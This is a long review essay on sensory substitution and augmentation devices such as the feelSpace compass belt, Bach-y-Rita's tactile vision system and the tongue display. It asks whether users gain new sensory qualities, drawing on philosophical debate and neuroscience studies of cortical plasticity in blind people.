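# Sensory substitution and augmentation: do new inputs produce new sensory qualities?

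## What would count as a new sensory quality

Sensory substitution uses one sense to give a person information that another sense normally supplies. In Braille, for example, a blind reader takes in by touch the words that a sighted reader takes in by eye. Engineers have built electronic versions since the 1960s, and the best known turn a camera image into patterns of touch or sound. In these devices, touch or hearing is the substituting modality, the sense that receives the device's signal, and vision is the substituted modality, the sense that normally supplies the information. Sensory augmentation also works through an existing sense, but it supplies information that no human sense normally supplies, such as the direction of magnetic north. Both kinds of device have practical uses. They also let psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers run experiments on two questions they otherwise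 mostly argue about: what makes seeing feel different from hearing, and whether an adult could come to feel something unlike anything she has felt before.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück built a belt, called feelSpace, that is lined with small vibrating motors. The version in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* has sixteen. A compass switches on whichever motor faces north, so the wearer feels a buzz at her navel when she faces north and at her left hip when she faces east. After wearing the belt all day for several weeks, she might feel north with a quality as different from vibration as colour is from sound. She might instead still feel ordinary vibration and know what it means. Or the belt might guide her without her feeling anything, so that she takes the right turn at a junction but can't say why.

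A sensory quality is what a sensory experience is like for the person having it, such as the look of red or the feel of a buzz. Philosophers call what any experience is like its phenomenal character. Someone wearing a device that signals north by buzzing gains a new sensory quality only if she comes to feel north in a way she has never felt anything before. If she simply reads the familiar buzzing as a compass, she is remapping, which means using a familiar quality to carry new information, as a telegraph operator does with beeps.

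A signal that wearers no longer feel is harder to interpret. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition*, in a short summary of the belt work, describes wearers who stopped noticing the vibration over several weeks but still used it for their sense of direction. The vibration might have guided them without being experienced. They might also have stopped paying attention to it, as people stop noticing their shoes but can feel them again when they try. A wearer who no longer mentions the vibration could also be experiencing a new sensory quality in its place.

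Another difficulty in separating a new quality from remapping is that a user who says "there is something in front of me" may be reporting either a sensory experience or a judgement she drew from ordinary touch. The philosopher Macpherson (2018) discusses this problem at length in *Sensory Substitution and Augmentation*. The standard test is whether the impression persists once the user knows it is false. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines lying across a pair of converging ones still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, whereas a rational person drops a judgement she knows is false. One could test the belt by holding a magnet near its compass. If north still seemed to lie where the belt indicated, even to a wearer who knew about the magnet, that would suggest an experience. But Macpherson objects that the user may be judging only that things *appear* a certain way. That judgement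 is true, so it could persist as well, and the test would not distinguish it from an experience.

Different wearers may also get different results. Of the four people who trained with the first belt, two reported a change in their perceptual experience and two did not. Macpherson sees no need to assume that either pair was wrong. People differ in how much they practice with a device, in how motivated they are, and perhaps in their brains.

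### Four things called new

People who write about these devices use "new" in at least four senses, and much of the disagreement comes from shifting between these senses.

A new basic quality is one that a person could not assemble from qualities she already knows, just as someone who had seen only greys could not assemble red. A new combination is a weaker kind of novelty. A pianist who plays an unfamiliar chord hears something new to her, though she knows every note in it. A person can also perceive new objects and properties through familiar qualities. The first person to look at pond water through a microscope saw creatures nobody had seen before, in ordinary shapes and colours. The last kind of novelty is new knowledge or skill. A sailor who learns that a red dawn means bad weather can use the sky to forecast, though it looks the same as before.

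A woman who feels only buzzing from the belt can still gain everything on this list except a new basic quality. She has a new skill, because she can now keep her bearings in fog. She also has a new combination of sensations. When she turns, she feels the buzz move around her waist while the street moves across her field of view and her inner ear registers the turn, and she has never had those sensations together before.

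When the wearer turns to the right, the buzz moves to the left by the same angle, so it always indicates north. With practice, she may stop experiencing the buzz as an event on her skin and start experiencing it as being about that direction. Psychologists call this distal attribution, which means experiencing a signal as being about something in the world rather than the stimulated spot on the body. Something similar happens when a blind person walking with a white cane feels the kerb at the far end of the cane. With distal attribution, the wearer would perceive a property she had never perceived before, north, but the buzz could still feel the same as a phone vibrating in a pocket.

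Aristotle's account of the senses gives a reason to expect devices to stop at this point. He distinguished properties that only one sense can detect, such as colour or sweetness (the "proper sensibles"), from those that several senses share, such as shape, size and position (the "common sensibles"). Direction is a shared property, since touch, hearing and sight all supply it already, so a wearer who perceives north through her skin is putting a familiar kind of spatial content to a new use. To consider an unshared property, Macpherson imagines a device for taste in which pressure on the little finger stands for saltiness, pressure on the ring finger for sweetness, and so on across the hand. If someone who had never tasted anything wore the device and was told the code, it is very hard to believe that she would start tasting salt. More likely, she would feel pressure on her finger and conclude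 that salt was present.

Macpherson thinks it likely, but does not claim to have proved, that devices can convey only the shared properties, at least to people who have no memory of the missing ones. If that is right, success with the belt is poor evidence for a new basic quality, because the belt may work without one. Conversely, a wearer might feel a new kind of tingle that told her nothing about north or anything else.

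### How to tell one sense from another

The title of the Osnabrück group's original report described the aim as learning "the sixth sense". A new sensory modality, meaning a sense such as sight or touch, and a new sensory quality don't necessarily occur together, because phenomenal character is only one of several criteria people use to count senses.

In 1962, the philosopher H. P. Grice set out four criteria for distinguishing the senses: the sense organ, the physical stimulus, the properties perceived, and the character of the experience. Gray (2012), in *On the Nature of the Senses*, explains that Grice suggested any one of them might decide whether an unfamiliar sense is a new one. Later writers added the user's behaviour and the pattern that links her movements to her sensations. These criteria agree on ordinary sight, hearing and touch, but they conflict on devices. Macpherson shows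 how badly they conflict on the most famous device, the tactile-vision system of the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita, in which a camera image drives a grid of vibrating pins against the user's back.

Classifying a sense by its organ gives different answers depending on what counts as the organ. If the organ is the camera, the user is seeing, provided that a camera is a kind of eye. If a camera is not an eye, she has a new sense. If the organ is her skin, the sense is touch, and if it is the whole apparatus, including her skin, the sense is again new. Classifying by stimulus raises the same problem, because the stimulus could be either the light that falls on the lens or the pins that press on her back.

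The properties perceived look more promising as a criterion, but they don't clearly match either vision or touch. Users learn to pick out the shape and size of things at a distance, which sounds like vision and very unlike touch. But the device carries no information about hue, and Aristotle, like most philosophers since, held that we cannot see shape without seeing colour. If the sense were touch, we would expect users to perceive the temperature and pressure of these distant things, and they don't. So it may be neither vision nor touch. The character of the experience is open to all the same doubts, and it is also unclear whose report of it to trust.

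The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Users recognise objects and point to them accurately, and Morgan (1977), who argued for this criterion, concluded that either they really see or there can be no scientific psychology. Yet naming an object in about ten seconds counts as good performance with such a device, and a sighted person is much faster. The last criterion, from *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O’Regan and Noë, 2001), is how sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. By this standard the device is partly visual, because things get larger as the user approaches and shift to the right as she turns left, exactly as in sight, though colour and stereo depth are missing.

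O'Callaghan (2021) remarks that philosophers have proposed many criteria for distinguishing the senses but still lack a satisfactory account of what makes two senses distinct. In an earlier paper, Macpherson proposed using all the criteria instead of choosing among them. Each criterion becomes one dimension of a space in which every actual or possible sense has a position, and the question "is it vision or touch?" then matters much less. On this view, perception through Bach-y-Rita's device has its own position, somewhat like sight and somewhat like touch, and so counts as a distinct modality.

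Classifying senses by their organs seems sensible, but it makes a new sense too easy to acquire. If the compass counts as the organ, the belt wearer has a magnetic sense on the first morning, before she has learned anything, whereas if the skin does, she will only ever be using touch. Neither classification describes what wearing the belt is like, so calling it a sixth sense doesn't settle whether it produces a new sensory quality.

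### Why a belt might produce a new quality, and why it might not

The theory behind that last criterion gives the most definite reason to expect a new quality. O'Regan, a psychologist, and Noë, a philosopher, start from the fact that nothing about a nerve impulse identifies the sense it comes from. They compare the brain to a team steering a remote-controlled submersible around the wreck of the Titanic after a sea monster has scrambled the control cable. The engineers no longer know which dial belongs to the cameras and which to the sonar, but they can work it out by pressing levers and watching the pattern of changes.

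A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful relation between a perceiver's movements and the resulting changes in sensory signals. In vision, the image on the retina expands as the body moves forward, shifts when the eyes turn, and disappears during a blink. In hearing, blinking has no effect, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at each ear, and walking towards the source makes the sound louder without much affecting its pitch. According to O'Regan and Noë, the senses consist in these patterns. They hold that seeing is exploring the world in a way governed by the visual contingencies, with a practical grasp of them. They think looking for an extra ingredient that makes seeing visual is as pointless as looking for an inner essence that makes riding a horse feel different from riding a motorcycle.

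Awareness requires a little more than grasping the rules. A driver deep in conversation adjusts her speed to the car ahead without noticing that it is red. She becomes aware of the colour only when she uses it in thought, speech or planning. The theory therefore allows for a belt that guides its wearer without being felt.

If the rules make the quality, the route by which signals reach the brain should not matter. O'Regan and Noë conclude that for the camera device, delivery through the skin "should be irrelevant" so long as the stimulation obeys the right laws. With the belt, when the wearer turns, the buzz moves around the body by the same angle in the opposite direction. Walking a few steps straight ahead does not move it, and neither does shutting the eyes or blocking the ears. No natural human sense follows that set of rules, so a wearer who masters them should have a distinct kind of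 experience. In *Beyond sensory substitution*, the first report on the belt, Nagel, Carl and colleagues said they aimed to produce new sensorimotor contingencies "and, hence, a new quality".

König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, later made a milder version of the prediction, that training would change how wearers perceive space and the belt's signal. Either a newly perceived property or a new combination of old qualities would satisfy that. In the interviews they cite, wearers reported an altered sense of space but no perception of the magnetic field. Results can therefore be "compatible with" the theory even if nobody has felt a new basic quality.

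The theory also blurs the line between a quality and a skill. For O'Regan and Noë, experience is something people do, and its qualities are aspects of that activity rather than properties of a state inside the head. On that view, a sufficiently distinctive new skill of perceptual exploration is a new quality, so it is a mistake to grant the skill and then ask whether the quality came with it, whereas their opponents think this is the only question worth asking.

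The main rival view dates from 1838, when the physiologist Johannes Müller proposed that each sensory nerve has its own "specific energy". In the modern version, as described by O'Regan and Noë, who reject it, a sensation is visual because it travels along particular nerve pathways from the retina to particular regions of the brain. An earlier experiment by Isaac Newton fits this view. When he pushed a blunt needle between his eyeball and the bone behind it, he saw coloured circles, although the stimulus was pressure. By the same logic, the belt's motors excite the nerves of touch, so the wearer will feel touch, whatever the signal is about. Even if she learns to use the belt superbly and stops noticing it, the result on this view is remapping rather than a new sensory quality.

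O'Regan and Noë object that Müller's rule doesn't explain why one bundle of neurons should give rise to colours and another to sounds. That is a fair complaint, but the rule could still be right about what the wearer will feel even if nobody can say why it holds. One can also ask O'Regan and Noë why obeying one set of rules should feel like anything. They answer that nothing is left to explain once the activity and its uses are in place, which mostly persuades people who already share their view of experience.

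Classifying a sensory quality by pathway can also give a different result from classifying it by brain area, as when touch signals reach the visual cortex of a blind person. Activity there may still produce a visual quality (cortical dominance), or it may produce a tactile one (cortical deference).

The belt is a good test case because it leaves the wearer's nerve endings as they were and changes only the rule linking her turns to the buzz, but either result would be open to dispute. If she reports a new quality, a defender of the pathway view can say that weeks of training altered where in the brain the signal ends up. A defender of the sensorimotor theory can explain a report of plain buzzing by saying that she never mastered the rule. To test that second explanation, an experimenter needs a measure of mastery that does not rely on what the wearer says she feels, such as a task she can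 do only if her brain has absorbed the rule.

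## Camera images felt on the skin and tongue

In San Francisco in the late 1960s, blind volunteers sat in a dental chair, aimed a television camera around a laboratory, and named objects from a pattern of vibration on their backs. They were using the first model of Paul Bach-y-Rita's tactile vision substitution system. Experimenters could measure how well the volunteers used the device by counting their mistakes. How it felt to use is much less certain, because the published record contains only scattered remarks about it, which philosophers have debated for decades.

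### How the device works

The camera stood on a tripod. The user aimed it by turning two wheels and magnified the picture with a zoom lever. Electronics then reduced the picture to a grid of 20 by 20 points, each either on or off. The back of the chair held a matching grid of 400 small vibrators, 12 millimetres apart, which covered a square of skin about ten inches across (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970, *Seeing with the skin*). Wherever the picture was bright, the corresponding vibrator buzzed sixty times a second, so a white cup on a black table produced a cup-shaped patch of vibration on the user's back. An oscilloscope screen displayed the same 400 points so that sighted people could try the tasks by eye with an equally coarse picture.

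The team started with the back because it is large and fairly flat, and later put vibrators on the belly and the thigh. One blind person worked on an electronics assembly line by pressing their abdomen against a 100-point grid clipped to the bench, with a camera in place of the microscope's eyepiece. *Seeing with the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek, 2003) describes that job and a newer display for the tongue, a thin plastic strip with 144 gold-plated electrodes in a 12 by 12 grid, under three centimetres across. The tongue works well because saliva conducts electricity well and because the tongue needs only about 3 per cent of the voltage that a fingertip does. The display can also show shades of grey by varying the current.

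All of these pictures are crude. Suarez, Acosta Navas and colleagues, in *Sensory Substitution and Non-Sensory Feelings*, cite an eye-chart test in which trained users of Bach-y-Rita's system averaged 20/430, meaning they could read at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read at 430.

### What the first users could do

The team announced the device in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (*Nature*, 1969), presenting it as both an aid for blind people and a way to study how the nervous system processes incoming signals. By then, six blind people had undergone "extensive training and testing", according to the passage that Active Archives reprints in *A vision substitution system*. The next year, White and colleagues reported that the chair had been tried by twenty-five people blind from birth, five who lost their sight later in childhood, and more than fifty blindfolded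 sighted people. Most participants did only some of the tests. Eight of the blind volunteers had spent over forty hours in the chair.

The results with circles, squares and triangles show how much depended on control of the camera. With the camera fixed and nobody telling them whether they were right, users were still close to guessing after sixty trials. With correction, they reached 60 per cent after 54 trials and took about six seconds over each answer. When they had correction and could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every answer right by the third block of eighteen trials, in a second or less. Correction was available in both of the last two conditions, so the improvement points to the camera. (If the same people went through the conditions in order, practice would have helped too, and White and colleagues don't say whether they did.)

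Sweeping the camera can help a user tell which way a stripe runs. If she pans sideways across a vertical stripe, the line of buzzing moves across her back, but if she tilts the camera up and down, nothing changes. Beginners also tended to pan until a shape entered and left the picture, which suggests that they were attending to how its leading edge changed.

Users could still make some judgements with a fixed camera. Six experienced blind users judged whether sets of parallel lines were vertical or horizontal, mostly without moving the camera. They and six sighted people using the oscilloscope made one mistake between them in 480 trials, and the two groups were about equally fast. The blind users did worse on a photograph of a tilted checkerboard, where they had to say which of its four sides was farthest away. They all scanned with the camera, scored 83 per cent and took 8.4 seconds, against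 97 per cent and 2.8 seconds for the sighted group.

Ordinary objects took longer to learn. A new one, such as a telephone or a stuffed animal, could take fifteen minutes to identify at first, but often took under ten seconds by the fifth attempt, and each new object took less time to learn than the one before. Users could then describe several objects arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. They judged distance largely by height in the picture, since the camera looked down at the table and farther objects appeared higher. Scadden, a member of the team, confirmed this in the dissertation *Perception of patterned vibratory stimulation* (1971) by sloping the table away from the user until the height difference disappeared. Users then had trouble judging distance unless one object overlapped another or they could use small differences in size.

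### How a pattern on the back can be about something in front

Suppose a friend holding up a white disc walks towards the camera, and at four metres the disc sets off a patch four vibrators wide. The width of the image is proportional to the disc's width divided by its distance, so the patch is eight vibrators wide at two metres and sixteen at one metre. On the user's back, it grows from about five centimetres across to nearly twenty. If the friend walks at a steady metre per second, the first doubling takes two seconds and the next takes one, so the patch spreads faster and faster. Its width divided by its rate of growth gives the time left before the disc reaches the camera, so the pattern contains that information even if the user doesn't know the disc's size or distance.

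She learns much less from a patch that stays still on her skin. Eight active vibrators could mean a plate across the room, a coin near the lens, or just something happening to her back. But if she turns the camera to the right, the patch slides to the left, and it returns when she turns the camera back. An insect crawling across her skin would keep crawling wherever the camera pointed. Once she has learned this rule, she can attribute shifts that match her own movements to the camera and treat any other change as something moving in the room. She can then take the spreading patch to be about the disc.

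White and colleagues proposed that this match between the user's movements and the shifting pattern is necessary and sufficient for distal attribution to a stable outside world. "Necessary" looks too strong, because Scadden describes experiments in which people felt vibration on the chest as coming from about three feet in front of them, although by Scadden's account they had no camera or other sensor to steer. The experiments were by Georg von Békésy, who studied hearing and the skin senses. Seeing the source helped, but once people had seen it, the effect continued without their looking.

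Some users ducked when a sudden turn of the zoom lever magnified the image, although nothing in the room had moved. They may have experienced something rushing at them, or they may have flinched because many vibrators switched on at once. White and colleagues don't mention a comparison in which the same number of vibrators came on without the pattern spreading. Without one, the ducking is weaker evidence that users experienced an approaching object.

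One of the experienced users was a psychologist, blind from birth, who had taught students for several years that an object takes up more of the visual field as it approaches. One day in the chair, he felt this happen as somebody brought an object towards the camera, and he had what White and colleagues call "a genuine 'aha' experience". He was perceiving a relation he had known only from books. This was new to him, but he could have perceived it through the ordinary feeling of a buzzing patch getting bigger.

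People can also judge distance correctly without any such experience. Scadden played three people a videotape of a six-inch circle at four distances between five and twenty feet. After ten practice trials, all three judged the distance correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. They might only have been following a rule that a bigger patch means a nearer circle. Scadden suspected that blind users began with rules like this and that their judgements later became more immediate, though he based the later change on "some subjective observations" and not on a measurement.

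The users' learning was not confined to the skin they had trained. Scadden tested five people with over a hundred hours of practice using their backs, presenting letters of the alphabet on a smaller grid. They recognised more than four-fifths of the letters on the belly and significantly fewer on the back, although he always tested the back last, so practice during the experiment should have favoured it. He thought the bones of the back might be spreading the vibration. If the users had learned only what certain spots on their backs meant, they should have had to start again on the belly.

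### What users said about the experience

Users talked about feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but about objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. The 1969 paper adds that they said this spontaneously, which makes it less likely that the experimenters suggested it. According to *From Sensory Substitution to Perceptual Supplementation*, the change comes gradually, after about fifteen hours of learning, as users stop being conscious of the rapidly changing sensations on their skin. Neither White and colleagues nor the reprinted part of the 1969 paper reports how many people described the change or what words they used.

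Gerard Guarniero, who was blind from birth, trained for three weeks with a device that turned camera images into vibrations on his back. He described the experience in a short 1974 article, *Experience of Tactile Vision*. Soon after he learned to scan with the camera, he wrote, the sensations stopped feeling as if they were on his back, and he became less and less aware of the vibrating pins. Objects came to have a top and bottom and a left and right side, but no depth. They were arranged in a two-dimensional space, though he could not say exactly where that space was.

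Guarniero stopped feeling the images on his skin, but he didn't perceive them at any definite distance. His account therefore differs from the usual summary, in which the feeling moves from the skin out into the room, and it suggests that a user can lose awareness of the vibration without perceiving things in depth. The properties he lists are all spatial, and touch can supply every one of them. He describes no additional quality comparable to colour. But he had never seen anything, so he could not have said whether his experience resembled sight.

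Scadden ran into the same difficulty when he rotated two upright pegs in front of the camera. Sighted people can see such a display turning in depth. About twenty-five people blind from birth felt it through the chair, and none reported movement in depth. Most felt two lines come together and draw apart. After exploring the pegs with their hands, they always identified the display correctly, but Scadden wrote that whether their experience was then like a sighted person's "is not known". Three of thirty blindfolded sighted people felt the pegs rotate, while ten out of thirty saw the rotation on the equally coarse oscilloscope. Scadden suggested that the three were drawing on their experience of seeing.

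### The "absence of qualia"

Bach-y-Rita and colleagues claim in *Seeing with the Brain* that touch can provide both visual information and "the subjective qualities of seeing". Later in the paper, they report that experienced blind users were "very disappointed when perception was not accompanied by qualia". Philosophers normally use "qualia" to mean phenomenal character, and on that reading the two statements seem to contradict each other.

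The examples suggest that Bach-y-Rita and colleagues were instead referring to emotion. Users could make out a *Playboy* centrefold, but it "carried no emotional message". Others recognised the face of a wife or girlfriend and found the experience unpleasant because it conveyed no feeling. The researchers compare this to swearing in a language learned as an adult, when the speaker knows what the words mean but they have no force. Their examples of success are emotional too. A blind baby using the system smiled when he recognised a toy and reached for it, and a blind ten-year-old was enchanted by the flicker of a candle flame.

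Suarez and colleagues take "absence of qualia" to mean an absence of emotional and aesthetic response, and the cases support this reading. The evidence suggests that the disappointed users lacked the emotion they expected to feel. The reports don't establish whether they also lacked a visual quality. A man blind from birth has never experienced a visual quality, so he can't miss one, and Bach-y-Rita and colleagues don't say when the disappointed users lost their sight.

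People who see can have visual experiences without the emotions that usually accompany them. Suarez and colleagues discuss S.B., who lost his sight at ten months and regained it through surgery at 52. He could soon recognise objects and read a clock, but facial expressions conveyed no emotion to him and sightseeing bored him. In Capgras syndrome, a patient sees a close relative's face without any feeling of familiarity and concludes that the person is an impostor. So the lack of an emotional response to the centrefold doesn't show that the device failed to produce a visual quality. The baby's smile isn't evidence that it succeeded either, because babies also smile at voices.

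Poor resolution may explain some of the disappointment. A face shown in 400 points might be clear enough to identify someone but too coarse to show her expression, and some users took many hours to detect facial features in photographs. Suarez and colleagues doubt that sharper pictures would be enough. They imagine a device that conveys all the information in a rose's smell through vision, and think it plausible that this alone would not give a person the pleasure of smelling it. Bach-y-Rita was more hopeful and expected the feelings to develop with long use, especially from infancy. If they did, users would feel a familiar emotion in response to a new source, but that would not be a new sensory quality.

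The remaining evidence for "the subjective qualities of seeing" is mostly spatial. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues point out that trained users experience the image in space and use perspective, parallax and looming. These are ways of perceiving layout, which is also possible through touch and hearing. Their planned tactile "colours", distinguishable sensations produced by varying the electrical pulses, would go beyond layout, but a user who learned that one kind of tingle meant red would, at least at first, be remapping. Bach-y-Rita is more cautious in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*, where he leaves it to philosophers to decide whether his users have vision or "vision" in quotation marks.

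### Is it like seeing, or is it touch?

O'Regan, Noë and the philosopher Susan Hurley, who wrote with Noë on the subject in 2003, take trained use of the device to be like vision. They base this on the sensorimotor theory, because the pattern on the skin changes with the user's movements in many of the ways that visual input does. Noë makes the claim cautiously. Froese and Spiers (2007), in *Toward a Phenomenological Pragmatics of Enactive Perception*, quote him as saying that the experiences are "if not fully visual, then vision-like to some extent".

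They contrast this with the views of two philosophers who think the users are still feeling touch. Ned Block (2003) suggested that the device may give "spatial perception via tactile sensation". Jesse Prinz (2006) guessed that users make "automatic inferences" from what they feel on the skin to where things are. These positions differ on an important point, though they are usually grouped together. Block allows that a user may perceive the disc in front of her through touch, whereas Prinz thinks she feels her back and very quickly infers where the disc is.

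Trained users stop noticing their skin, but this does not show that their experience is like vision. Guarniero became less and less aware of the pins, and a defender of the vision-like view can argue that this would be odd if the experience consisted of tactile sensation. But a white cane user is also unaware of any sensation in his hand, as Bach-y-Rita and colleagues themselves say, and nobody concludes that he sees the kerb. Froese and Spiers describe a similar case from their own work with the Enactive Torch, a hand-held device that vibrates according to the distance of whatever it points at. After about an hour of practice, one of them found that corners and open doors had taken on a pattern he could describe as "touching objects out there". So an experience can be about distant things and still feel like touch to the person having it.

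O'Regan, Noë and Hurley have a decent answer to that, because the cane and the torch obey different rules from the camera. A cane has to make contact, and the torch probes one direction at a time, whereas the camera delivers a whole picture that expands and slides as the user moves. Their theory therefore predicts that the cane should feel more like touch and the camera more like sight. They would need evidence that people trained on both notice such a difference, but the early reports contain no such comparison.

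Prinz objects that a description of what users can do doesn't establish what their experience is like. Fast enough inference would explain how they name objects and judge distances, and perhaps why they duck. Sensorimotor theorists won't accept this, because they don't separate the quality of an experience from the skill. Neither side would change its view if users became more accurate or trained for longer.

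Apart from that, the published claims differ less than the tone of the debate suggests. If a user is aware of a disc in front of her, and the pattern changes as a visual image would, her experience is "vision-like to some extent". It may also be spatial perception through tactile sensation. Noë and Block could both be right. They would disagree only if one said that a visual quality had replaced the tactile one, or that the feel had not changed at all since the first day.

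The reports support the claim, accepted by both sides, that trained users become aware of where things are beyond their bodies. They also support Block's mild doubt that the experience is *exclusively* visual, since users talk about their backs when the camera is fixed. They can't show whether Block or Prinz is right, because a user would say "there is something in front of me" whether she perceived the object or inferred it. They also can't establish that a visual quality has appeared, because people blind from birth have nothing to compare it with, and blindfolded sighted people may be adding visual images from memory, as Scadden's three subjects may have done with the pegs. People who lost their sight but remember seeing would at least know what they were being asked about. White and colleagues had five volunteers who went blind later in childhood, but don't report what the experience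 was like for any of them.

Froese and Spiers complain that the debate is now about "interpretations of interpretations". Philosophers are reading experimenters' summaries of what users said, and Froese and Spiers found no evidence that anyone in the debate had used the device. Prinz admits that he had not. They want researchers to train on such devices themselves and learn to describe their experience in detail. This would produce much better descriptions than those from 1969, but most researchers can see, so it would leave open what the device is like for someone who has never seen. Other experimenters have stimulated the visual cortex of blind people trained on the tongue display to find out whether they would report seeing or feeling something.

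## Touch signals in the visual cortex of blind users

In sighted people, the visual cortex processes signals from the eyes. In many people who have been blind since early childhood, it also becomes active when they touch things. If this region produces visual experience no matter what activates it, a blind woman using Bach-y-Rita's device might really see something. If the quality of the experience depends on the signals the region receives, she will only feel touch. Reports of either result are easier to interpret than those from the dental chair, because a flash of light is hard to confuse with a tingle on the tongue.

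### Dominance and deference

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë distinguished cortical dominance, in which a brain area keeps its usual sensory quality, from cortical deference, in which the quality changes to suit a new input.

Their main example of dominance is phantom limbs. The parts of the touch cortex that serve the face and the arm lie side by side, and after an arm is amputated, signals from the face seem to spread into the area that used to serve the arm. When someone strokes the patient's cheek, the patient often feels it on both the cheek and the missing arm. Synaesthesia, in which stimulation of one sense regularly causes an experience belonging to another, may be a second example. Some people see yellow when they hear the word "Wednesday", and brain scans of people with coloured hearing show activity in a colour area of the visual cortex while they listen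 to speech.

Hurley and Noë cite experiments on ferrets as evidence for deference. Experimenters operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye fed the auditory cortex, and cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In some ferrets, they rewired only one half of the brain. They trained these animals to respond one way to light and another way to sound, presenting both to the normal half, and then flashed a light where only the rewired half could detect it. The ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light. Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues (2011) report in *The nature of consciousness in the visually deprived brain* that hamsters with similar wiring learn visual tasks as well as normal hamsters do, and lose the ability if the auditory cortex is destroyed.

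Ned Block told Hurley and Noë that the auditory cortex might have taken over the function of vision without taking on its quality. The ferrets' choice of the response for light is some evidence against this, because an animal that heard the flash should have chosen the response for sound. But the flash might have felt like neither light nor sound, and the ferret would still have had to choose a response.

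Cohen and colleagues (1997) used transcranial magnetic stimulation to study early-blind Braille readers. In this technique, a coil held against the scalp delivers brief magnetic pulses that disturb the brain tissue underneath. Pulses over the visual cortex caused reading mistakes, and the readers reported missing dots, extra dots, or dots that made no sense. The same pulses had no effect on touch in sighted people. Hurley and Noë think this rules out Block's kind of doubt.

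The readers' fingers were already on the dots when the pulses reached the visual cortex, so the pulses only disturbed a sensation that touch was providing. Perhaps the visual cortex helps to sort out the pattern while the feeling itself arises in the touch cortex. Damage to the visual cortex can stop a person from reading Braille. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes an expert blind reader who lost the ability completely after a stroke on both sides of her visual cortex. But that doesn't establish where the feeling of the dots came from. Hurley and Noë suggest a better experiment, applying the pulse when the person isn't reading to find out whether she still feels a touch.

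### The sensorimotor explanation

Whether an area dominates or defers might depend on whether the new signals come from a different sense, but synaesthesia seems to be a case of dominance across two senses. It might also depend on age, if areas defer only when the rerouting happens while the brain is still developing. Hurley and Noë think the age explanation may have some merit, but they would still want to know why age matters.

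Hurley and Noë's own explanation extends the sensorimotor theory, in which a brain area takes on the quality of the pattern of movement and sensation it becomes part of. As a blind woman moves her finger along a line of Braille, the dots under it change, and her visual cortex becomes part of that pattern, so its activity feels like touch. The amputee sits still while somebody else strokes his cheek, so the new signal is not tied to his movements or his other senses, and the area keeps its old quality. Hurley and Noë predict that if he stroked his own cheek while watching in a mirror, the quality would defer to the new input. They treat deference as the norm and dominance as the exception, and admit that they have no worked-out explanation of synaesthesia.

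Deference alone doesn't favour this theory over Müller's. Signals from the skin might feel like touch wherever they end up in the brain, simply because they came from the skin. To decide between the two theories, Hurley and Noë need a case where the quality of experience changes even though the nerves carry the same signals to the same places. They use Bach-y-Rita's device, where the signal goes from the skin to the touch cortex both before and after training. But the device provides such a case only if the trained users' experience became visual, which the early reports could not establish.

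Hurley and Noë also discuss goggles that swap left and right. Taylor (1962) described a wearer for whom things on the left eventually looked as if they were on the left again. The change was piecemeal. After much cycling, buildings looked the right way round while the writing on their signs was still reversed. Harris objected that sight had stayed reversed and that the felt position of the wearer's limbs had changed to match it. Hurley and Noë reply that some quality changed in either case, without any rerouting in the brain. That's fair, but the qualities were looking or feeling to the left, which are both spatial and familiar, so the change is much smaller than touch becoming sight.

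### Touches on the tongue from a pulse to the visual cortex

In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia* (2006), Kupers, Fumal and colleagues describe an experiment close to the one Hurley and Noë had suggested. They applied TMS to the visual cortex of blind people and blindfolded sighted people before and after a week of training on the tongue display, which turns images into mild electrical tingling.

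Before training, three of the blind participants felt touches on their fingertips when the pulse arrived, presumably because they read Braille. After training, four felt touches on the tongue, three of whom had lost their sight early and one late. The 2011 review describes the sensation as a brief, distinct tingling whose strength, extent and location depended on the spot of visual cortex under the coil.

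None of the trained sighted participants felt anything on the tongue, although they did the task equally well. Nine of the ten saw phosphenes, which are flashes seen without light entering the eye. Two late-blind participants also saw phosphenes, but no early-blind participant did. The results therefore show deference in four blind people, and dominance in the sighted group and two of the late-blind. Kupers and colleagues emphasise the deference and conclude that what people experience "reflects the characteristics of its novel sensory input source".

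A week is very little time for new long-distance connections to grow, so training may instead have strengthened existing ones. There is evidence that even sighted adults have such connections. In *Rapid and reversible recruitment of early visual cortex for touch*, the visual cortex of blindfolded sighted people became involved in processing touch, and disrupting that region interfered with the processing. Twenty-four hours after the blindfold came off, disrupting it no longer had this effect.

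Those connections also allow another explanation of the tongue sensations. A pulse excites the cells under the coil, and that excitation can spread to the cells they connect to. If the visual cortex of trained blind users has strong links to the tongue area of the touch cortex, the pulse might activate that area and produce an ordinary tongue feeling. The sensation would then get its usual quality from the touch cortex, and the visual cortex might contribute none of it.

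One later result makes this interpretation somewhat less attractive. Kupers, Pappens and Maertens de Noordhout (2007), in *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming*, found that repeated pulses over the visual cortex increased blind readers' mistakes, while pulses over the touch cortex did not. The visual cortex evidently does more than pass signals along. But the experiment measured reading mistakes, and a region can be essential for reading Braille without being where the feeling of the dots arises. Suppressing the tongue area while stimulating the visual cortex would be a more direct test.

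### Lights from touches on the palm

In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, Ortiz, Poch and colleagues (2011) trained 18 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people to identify the orientation of lines by touch. The training took an hour a day, five days a week, for three months. Participants kept a hand still while a grid of small pins pressed a line into the palm once a second, about 3,600 times per session. The lines were vertical, horizontal or oblique, in random order, and did not come from a camera. By the end, participants almost never got the orientation wrong.

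During the last three weeks, seven of the blind participants spontaneously reported seeing lights. The lights began as flashes, lengthened into lines, and eventually matched the direction of the line on the palm, with an error rate below one per cent. A fifteen-year-old girl described steel-grey lines. Four of the seven said that they felt the touch less or not at all, including a sixteen-year-old who said of her white line, "I can see it but I do not feel it". The other eleven blind participants said they saw nothing when asked, and none of the sighted participants reported lights.

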